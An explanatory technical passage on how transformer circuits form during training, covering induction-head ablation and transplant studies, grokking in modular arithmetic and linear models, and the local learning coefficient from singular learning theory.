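Removing one head at a time can also make an important head look unnecessary. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only models on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the answer in the context.

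Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Accuracy was about 98% when the researchers removed the strongest one, and also when they kept it and removed all the other heads in its layer. The strongest head and the others could replace each other, so a small effect from removing one head is poor evidence that the head does nothing.

### Two measures of in-context learning

The in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats for nearly every model past the bump, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text, before the range the score measures. The score therefore misses most of large models' advantage in using a prompt.

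Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten examples and a question, such as ten countries paired with their capitals, followed by the name of an eleventh country. The right answer did not appear in the prompt, so the model could not copy it from there.

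They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head has a high function-vector score if the replacement makes the model more likely to give the right answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are hard to separate. The top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, although the top 2% for each score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice, the second time keeping any head in the top 2% for the other score.

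In the first version, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads did. In the second version, removing induction heads had little effect, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters the effect was about the same as that of removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

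The ranking changed when Yin and Steinhardt used almost the same score as Olsson and colleagues, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so copying helps predict it, while Yin and Steinhardt designed their few-shot test so that the answer could not be copied.

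Two features of the comparison favour function-vector heads. First, the researchers chose those heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They did use separate few-shot tasks for the final test. Second, they did not remove heads that belong to both groups, so the results leave out anything those heads contribute through induction. Neither point explains why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. The evidence is now against induction heads being the main mechanism for few-shot tasks in larger models once training is finished.

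The role of induction heads during training is less clear. In Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of these had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt did not see any function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

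Researchers speculate that induction heads help the model learn a more complex mechanism, one that few-shot learning depends on more. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. Because the more complex mechanism develops slowly, over more than 100,000 steps, it would be unlikely to leave a bump in the loss.

### Why the drop is sudden

Singh and colleagues intervened during training to find out why induction heads appear abruptly. Their model's loss first plateaued at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the model split its probability evenly between the two labels in the sequence. The loss then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed.

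Researchers repeated the training with one induction head and "clamped" parts of the computation, fixing them in their finished form from the first step. If the rest of the circuit then learned smoothly, the clamped parts must have been contributing to the plateau and sudden drop in the loss.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | After a plateau, over about 200,000 training steps |
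| Attention to the previous token | In much the same way |
| Everything the first layer does | More sharply, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying the label | Almost smoothly |
| The first layer and matching the query to the right label | Smoothly, with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the query to that information, and copying the label to the output. Each part is of little use without the others, much as in the parity example, where the output depended on a product of weights. Researchers had previously given copying little attention, often assuming it was easy to learn.

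Clamping also helped explain delays in the loss drop. Increasing the number of character classes delayed the drop by making matching harder to learn, and increasing the number of labels delayed it by making copying harder. Both changes shifted the full loss curve later, so researchers could not have told from the delay alone whether matching or copying was responsible.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (November 2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived the order in which such parts form in a still simpler model. The model reads a list of items with their labels and has to recall the label of one of them. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, three of these accounted for the induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the loss fell in almost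 the same way as in full training, but slightly sooner.

The three parts form in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. The output layer learns first, because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, which includes the right label. The second layer then learns to match the query to its label, using the weak signal about each item that the untrained first layer passes on. Finally, the first layer learns to attend to the right item, once the other two parts make this useful.

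The first part takes a time proportional to N, and the whole circuit takes a time proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the wait for long contexts. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, training uses exact average gradients, the inputs are at right angles to one another, and the question is always about the last pair. The same order may not hold in a language model.

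### Predicting when induction heads form

A second study from November 2025 predicted the timing of induction heads from the training settings alone. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on ordinary text with different batch sizes B and context lengths C. They found that the number of updates before the heads emerge is about

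U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The number of tokens is this figure multiplied by B and C. Its predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

For Pythia's batch size and context length, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. It is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, who used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. The formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens for those settings, but their reported window starts at about 1 billion. The slow rise in their learning rate may account for some of the difference, since the formula doesn't include the learning rate.

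Language models do not always acquire induction heads after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The formula also suggests a simple test of whether the heads cause the bump in the loss curve. If they do, changing the batch size should move the formation of the heads and the bump to the same new point in training.

Whether induction heads form also depends on how much copying helps predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred and how often the second token followed it again. When the first token recurred at 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the second token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 20% of the time. When the second token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often the first token recurred.

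With longer contexts, the heads formed after fewer updates, which seems to conflict with the result of Muşat and colleagues. But a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update. In the artificial task, each sequence still has one question, so a longer context only adds wrong answers to search through.

Models that formed induction heads earlier did not always reach a lower final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens and the total amount of training text held constant, raising the batch size to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss, but raising it further increased the final loss.

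### Circuits that replace one another

A network can pass through several circuits as it learns a task that requires more than copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on a task in which each item's label depended on which of three rules applied. The model saw four labelled items and had to label a different, fifth item, so it had to infer the rule.

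With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, each with a drop in loss. At first the network used memorised labels rather than the context, and its accuracy was 30% to 40%. It then began to use the labels in the context, but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally it linked each item to its label and reached 100%. The attention patterns changed at the same times as the accuracy.

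The middle strategy works by elimination. In a simplified version with two rules, the fifth item has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the context, the answer must be the other. With K classes, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. The expected accuracy is 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32, compared with 50% for guessing every time. Networks restricted to this strategy matched the calculation closely. With enough classes, the strategy improves accuracy so little that learning it would hardly change the curve.

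With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly because different heads could specialise in different circuits at the same time. Yet the attention measurements showed one head passing through the middle strategy. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the smooth curves of large language models could hide similar changes. Their experiment shows this can happen in a small network, but it didn't measure how often it happens in large ones.

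In-context learning can also fade away if training continues for long enough, according to a 2023 finding cited by Singh and colleagues. They say this may happen when several solutions compete. A network that can answer the training questions either from context or from memory can switch from one to the other without any rise in the training loss. To detect the switch, researchers would have to test the model on questions that it can answer only from context.

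### Transplanting the circuit

The most direct evidence that induction heads lower the loss on ordinary text comes from *What Survives the Reset*, published by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues in November 2026. They trained a donor model on one kind of data, reset its vocabulary and output layer, and trained it again on English. They compared it with a model of the same size, 127 million parameters, that started from random weights.

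Perplexity here is e raised to the power of the loss on held-out English text. A donor trained on English formed induction heads during its first training and reused them in the second. At one point its perplexity was about 30% lower than the random model's, a difference of 0.36 nats in loss. Most of this advantage disappeared between 15 and 30 million words, as the random model formed its own induction heads.

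This is another coincidence in time, so the researchers transplanted parts of the donor into a random model. The circuit consisted of two previous-token heads and four induction heads. It also needed the model's first layer, which supplies a constant signal that previous-token heads use to attend by position. In the reverse experiment, they reset the same parts of the donor to random weights. The table shows how much of the donor's advantage remained after 30 million words:

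| Part of the network | Transplanted into a random model | Reset in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The transplanted weights might have carried some knowledge of English as well as the circuit. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit by hand into a model with random weights. They used measurements of how the donor's heads behaved but copied none of its weights. After 30 million words, perplexity was 70.5 with the handmade circuit, 70.9 with the full donor and 88.4 with random weights.

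In this experiment, the researchers added the circuit early and the loss fell early, which is evidence the original argument lacked for ordinary text. They tested only one small architecture and did not test in-context learning directly. The benefit was also temporary. After 300 million words, the English donor was only about 1% ahead of the random model.

Fittschen and colleagues trained another donor on sequences of matched brackets, and it formed no induction heads. In its second training, it was about 15% ahead of the random model after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads. The cause of this early lead is unknown, but someone who saw only the loss might have attributed it to induction heads.

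### What the bump established

The loss curves of Olsson and colleagues show that something changed in the deeper models but not in the one-layer models. Both were trained on the same data and schedule, so the curves alone show that the change depended on something only the deeper models could do. The change is also visible in the average loss, so it had a large effect across the training text.

Aggregate loss curves could not show that the change involved repeated sequences. Losses on single tokens and tests with random tokens showed that. Supporting the claim that induction heads caused the improvement required interventions: smeared keys and ablations in the smallest models, and transplants in a somewhat larger one. The missing experiment for large models is to prevent induction heads from forming during training. If the bump in the loss curve then disappeared, the heads would be its cause,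 and if few-shot learning still developed normally, it would not depend on them.

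## Grokking: one curve, several explanations

Induction heads form at about the same time as the bump in the loss curve, but in grokking, a mechanism can start to form thousands of steps before the test results change. Models without circuits can produce much the same accuracy curve, so we can't determine its cause from the curve alone.

### The original curves

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. The numbers were represented by arbitrary symbols, so the network had no information about their order. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half hardly rose above chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

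The rise in validation accuracy looks sudden partly because the original graph plots training steps on a logarithmic axis. Counted in steps, the climb took roughly nine times as long as the wait before it. This weakens the natural reading of the graph, that the network first memorised the answers and then suddenly understood the rule.

During the wait, the held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it began to fall. While it rose, the network's predictions on held-out pairs were getting worse, though its accuracy on them stayed near chance.

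The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network had 25% to 30% of the table for training, removing 1% of the table from that data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing 5% would multiply the time by between five and eight. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. On a few tables, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table.

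### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with every training pair in each update. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 updates.

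The network treats addition as rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding a and b means turning through a's angle and then b's, and a sum above 112 wraps around automatically. The network uses several circles at once. On each one, neighbouring numbers are separated by an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The calculation has three steps:

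1. The embedding, which turns tokens into activations, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these to find the position of the sum, using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

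With a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network added up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

The researchers checked this account by breaking the network's scores into Fourier components, which are waves of different frequencies. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 nats that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

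### Progress before the jump

The circuit uses only a few key frequencies, whereas memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure the circuit and memorisation separately at each checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting all but the key frequencies, so it shows how well the circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, so it shows how well the network could do from memory.

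| Phase | Updates | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit began to form about 8,000 updates before the test loss dropped, so the timing of the drop doesn't show when the circuit formed. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the drop came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 4 over some wrong answer on a held-out pair, but the memorising weights give the wrong answer a lead of 6. The network gets the pair wrong until the second lead shrinks below 4, and then gets it right even if the circuit hasn't changed. The filter that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan applied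 to similar networks also revealed a general rule before that rule controlled the answers.

The evidence that cleanup caused the jump is mostly its timing. The weights shrank sharply as the test loss fell, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler weights). A more direct test would fork the run at update 9,000 and switch off weight decay in one copy. If the test loss stayed high in that copy while the restricted loss was low, the memorised answers would be keeping it high.

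Restricted and excluded loss could not have given a warning during the original run, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which the researchers found in the finished network. They also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. This measure doesn't require knowing which frequencies the final circuit uses, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, as test loss fell. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when a jump will happen. In a later self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that preceded the paper, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the work and that a small model on a clean task was unusually easy to interpret.

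### The same accuracy curve from linear regression

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced grokking in a model too simple to have circuits. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts its weights to match those of a hidden "teacher" with the same formula. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold ε.

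With Gaussian inputs, the errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L. Accuracy is the chance that an error falls between −√ε and √ε, which is

accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L))

where erf is a standard function for areas under the normal curve. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the test loss falls smoothly as e^(−t):

| Time t | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 7% |
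| 4 | 0.018 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 100% |

Most of the rise in accuracy happens between t = 4 and t = 8, although the loss falls by the same proportion in every unit of time and the model does not change abruptly as it crosses the threshold.

Test accuracy rises later than training accuracy because the training examples cover some directions of the input space poorly. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they count in full on new data. Let λ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. When λ is below 1, the test loss late in training is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss. For a strict threshold, it crosses later by about

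ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²) steps

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the delay is about 41 steps when λ is 0.1 and about 56,000 when λ is 0.9. When λ is above 1, the model never generalises perfectly.

Levi and colleagues describe grokking in this model as an artefact of how they define accuracy. Without weight decay, the linear model's test loss falls steadily from the start, and accuracy rises late because the loss has to cross a threshold first. That explanation doesn't carry over directly to the transformers, because their test loss didn't decline steadily. In the run on division, the held-out loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, and in Nanda and colleagues' runs the test loss itself dropped suddenly.

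Miller, O'Neill and Bui reported in 2023 that Gaussian processes can grok too. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from nearby training points, and training it typically adjusts only a few settings, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance. It has no layers in which a circuit could form. They also induced grokking by adding inputs that carried no information about the answer. Adding inputs raises λ in the linear model, which lengthens its delay. The researchers suggest that grokking may occur in any model whose training is guided by both error and complexity.

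### Predictions beyond the curve

In most explanations of grokking, a neural network fits its training data quickly, and a slower process then favours a general rule. These explanations all predict a late rise in test accuracy, so researchers need other observations to choose between them.

| Explanation | Source of the delay | Prediction that the accuracy curve can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The cheaper, general circuit forms slowly | Further training on too little data destroys generalisation |
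| Lazy-to-rich training | Hidden features hardly change at first | Features improve only when test accuracy rises |
| Softmax collapse | Rounding errors stop useful learning | Changing the arithmetic makes weight decay unnecessary |
| Weight norm | The weights are too large | Holding the weights at a different size changes the delay |

Varma and colleagues proposed the first of these explanations in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A memorising circuit forms quickly but needs larger weights with each example it stores. A general circuit forms slowly, but the size of the weights it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose memorising takes one unit of squared weight per example and the general circuit takes 2,000 units in total. Weight decay then favours memorising when there are fewer than 2,000 examples and the general circuit when there are more.

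The theory led them to predict two effects, which they then observed. In ungrokking, the test accuracy of a network that has already generalised collapses when it is trained further on less than the critical amount of data. In semi-grokking, a network trained on roughly the critical amount reaches only partial test accuracy, and does so late. Ungrokking is especially good evidence for the theory because nothing in an ordinary grokking curve suggests that removing data can reverse the process. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also found a critical amount in ordinary training on modular addition and subtraction. Their networks grokked when trained on 30% of the possible examples, but not on 25% or less.

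The lazy-to-rich account comes from Tanishq Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues. In lazy training, the network fits the data by recombining hidden features that stay almost fixed, while in rich training the features change. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of this account, in which features start to improve only when test accuracy does. They measured how many random dimensions of the last hidden layer were enough to separate the classes. On training examples, 20% to 80% of the total improvement in this measure came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and architecture. On test examples, the range was 5% to 50%.

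This rules out the strict version for most of the networks, though it is nearly right at 5%. Chou and colleagues propose instead that features improve slowly throughout, while the output layer adapts faster and fits the training examples. This agrees with the slow formation of the Fourier circuit, and their measure can be used without knowing the circuit.

Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer an explanation based on rounding in computer arithmetic. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change any answer. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by adding up their exponentials. If the right answer's score is 17 higher than another's, the other adds only e^(−17), or about 0.00000004, for every 1 the right answer adds, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the total to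 exactly 1. When this happens for every wrong answer, the computed loss is zero, and the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's score vanishes. In this account, weight decay matters because it keeps the scores small.

Prieto and colleagues report that networks can grok without weight decay if the exponential is replaced with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly. Singh and colleagues used StableMax and saw grokking after about 6,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 in earlier work. Without weight decay, however, their ordinary runs had not grokked after 15,000 steps. Rounding errors may therefore lengthen the delay but not be its main cause, although 15,000 steps is short compared with the original run.

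### Does the weight norm set the delay?

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued that grokking comes from a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Plotted against the norm, training loss looks like an L and test loss like a U, so a network with large weights can fit its training data but generalises only once its norm has fallen to the bottom of the U. They used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

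Networks with the same accuracy curve may not have learned by the same process. Chou and colleagues re-examined the earlier example with handwritten digits, in which researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The network's features got worse before the late improvement in accuracy. The grokking disappeared with ordinary starting weights and all the images. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay came from the unusual setup, not from slow progress towards a general rule.

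*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) shows that networks can grok while the norm rises. The experiments replaced weight decay with other kinds of regularization on addition modulo 97. When the regularization favoured weights close to zero for most connections, the norm grew even as the network generalised. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the strength of the regularization. Doubling the strength should therefore halve the delay, whichever property the regularization favours, as long as solutions with that property generalise.

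Singh and colleagues also saw grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay. But their networks learned partly from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation with a different prime. The teacher may have supplied information that a network normally has to learn from the training data, so the result is weaker evidence about the usual delay. The original million-step run is a cleaner example of grokking without weight decay, although Power and colleagues didn't report its norm.

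On the other side, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, changed the norm directly. They trained small networks to add modulo 59 and noted the norm at which they usually grokked. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights, and from some point after memorisation rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The table gives the median of 16 runs:

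| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm the researchers imposed, so no particular norm is necessary. For relative norms ρ between 85% and 125%, the grokking delay was proportional to about e^(7.5ρ), so every extra 10 percentage points roughly doubled it. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

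This also counts against the simpler explanation that larger weights slow learning because each step changes them by a smaller proportion. Raising the norm from 100% to 115% reduces the relative step by only 13% but more than triples the delay, far more than we would expect from the effect of the learning rate.

At 130%, none of the runs grokked within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000. The same researchers had earlier concluded from 20,000-step runs that a high norm prevents grokking.

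The law has limits. Below the usual norm, Truong and colleagues could not separate the faster grokking from the effect of stronger weight decay. Rescaling the weights once, instead of continuously, made little difference. With layer normalization, which most language models use to rescale activations, the delay largely stopped depending on the norm. In an attention model without layer normalization, the exponent was about 15 instead of 7.5, and nobody has derived either figure from theory. The longer delay at high norms did not fully carry over to sparse parity.

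*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) found that shaping the internal representations can override the effect of the norm. Training that pushed the representations towards the task's true structure made networks generalise up to 2.75 times as fast, while an equally strong push towards a wrong structure stopped them from generalising. When the researchers raised the norms of 15 ordinary networks to match those of the faster networks, none generalised within the step limit. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), an earlier paper from Truong's group, also compared networks with matched norms. It identified a narrowing of the representations, rather than growth in the norm, as the signal that comes just before generalisation.

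These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Grokking can occur while the norm rises, so a falling norm isn't necessary, but the clamping experiment shows that the norm can greatly change the delay in some networks. The norm probably matters most when it sets the size of the network's scores and nothing else is shaping the features.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers may agree that a network has learned to add but disagree about which algorithm it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two circuits, both with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. One was the rotation method, which they call the clock algorithm.

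The other, the pizza algorithm, also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. The scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

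The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A pizza network needs several circles to compensate for such failures. With only one, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

Zhong and colleagues told the circuits apart by checking how much the correct answer's score depended on a − b. Their measure runs from 0, when the score depends only on this difference, to 1, when the difference is irrelevant. It was 0.17 in a network with attention fixed to be uniform and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. In the first network, once they had isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Stronger attention favoured the clock over the pizza, because attention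 makes it easier to multiply two inputs.

Both circuits can bring the average loss close to zero, but losses on individual pairs might differ between them. A pizza network's predictions should be less confident when a and b are nearly opposite on its main circles, so its losses should vary with a − b in a way that a pure clock's would not.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged their embeddings in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Someone who saw a grokking curve and assumed the network used the rotation method, because researchers found it first, would often have been wrong.

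### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

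A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly. But a neuron that responds to one frequency still picks out a group of possible answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the one that best fits them all. This is also why Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies left only one answer with a high score.

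The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the frequencies are random, this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula shows that four frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score beats every other score by a tenth of its own value. For a modulus near 10,000, it would take eight. In trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

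That is a real test, but their other main theorem, that first-layer neurons respond to groups of nearby answers, is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm. It assumes that each neuron's response is a wave of a single frequency, and as they acknowledge, any such wave meets their definition. The support for it comes from their measurements, in which single-frequency waves fitted the first layer of nearly every network well. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated formulas.

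*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) questioned whether the clock and pizza circuits are distinct. Its researchers downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at whole groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both the clock network and the pizza network, the activations filled a disc, and both showed the dependence on a − b that was supposed to distinguish pizzas. The two networks had scored very differently on Zhong and colleagues' measure, so they aren't identical, but they may differ only in degree.

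Whether two networks use the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level | Description | Same in different networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Adds two numbers modulo p | Yes, if accuracy is perfect |
| Strategy | Combines several frequencies to single out the answer | Yes, in the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Circuit | Multiplies positions on a circle, or averages them | Not always, though the difference may be one of degree |
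| Weights | Particular frequencies and connections | No, they vary with the seed |

McCracken and colleagues similarly note that two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing the data differently. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, and argue that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they used the word for what a single circuit does.

Perfect test accuracy can establish the first row of the table. The second row requires measuring the neurons, and the third requires tests that distinguish particular circuits. Which row matters depends on the question. Knowing the shared strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, but predicting which pairs it is most likely to get wrong requires knowing whether it averages or multiplies.

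## Whether the local learning coefficient sees what the loss misses

Researchers had to analyze the trained network and find its five frequencies before they could track the circuit for modular addition. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, look for measurements that don't require this knowledge. Their main proposal is to record the local learning coefficient alongside the loss. The coefficient describes how much room there is around the current weights for other weights that perform about as well.

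The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to single points in a neural network's weight space and showed how to estimate it.

### Volume near a minimum

Suppose a network is at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks too, roughly as

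V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases there is also a logarithmic factor.)

If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, w₁² + … + w_d², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the local learning coefficient λ is d/2. If the loss is the fourth power of a single weight, w⁴, the weight can lie anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

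When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1. The coefficient is therefore a rough count of the directions in which the weights can't move freely. It doesn't measure steepness, since w² and 100w² both give 1/2. Redundant weights lower the coefficient. If the loss is (u + v)², a change in u can cancel a change in v, so the two weights together contribute only 1/2.

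Two networks with the same loss can have different local learning coefficients. Barez and colleagues note that the coefficient has differed between models trained under different settings to similar training losses.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Singular learning theory predicts which solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer. After n training examples, each region of weights has a free energy of approximately

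F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest loss in the region. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. The complex solution lowers the first term by 0.01n and raises the second by 10 ln n. These changes cancel at about 9,100 examples. The simple solution is more probable before that point, and the switch to the complex one as n grows past it is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense.

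The formula also gives a reason to look for changes in a model while its loss is flat. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient has the lower free energy, so a learner could become simpler without becoming more accurate.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues' method instead starts from a checkpoint and takes many small random steps. At each step, the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, a second force pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and random noise pushes them about. The estimate is

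λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ sets the strength of the pull towards low loss relative to the noise. For a loss of aw², the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) whatever the value of a, so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴ the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. These results ignore the pull back to the checkpoint.

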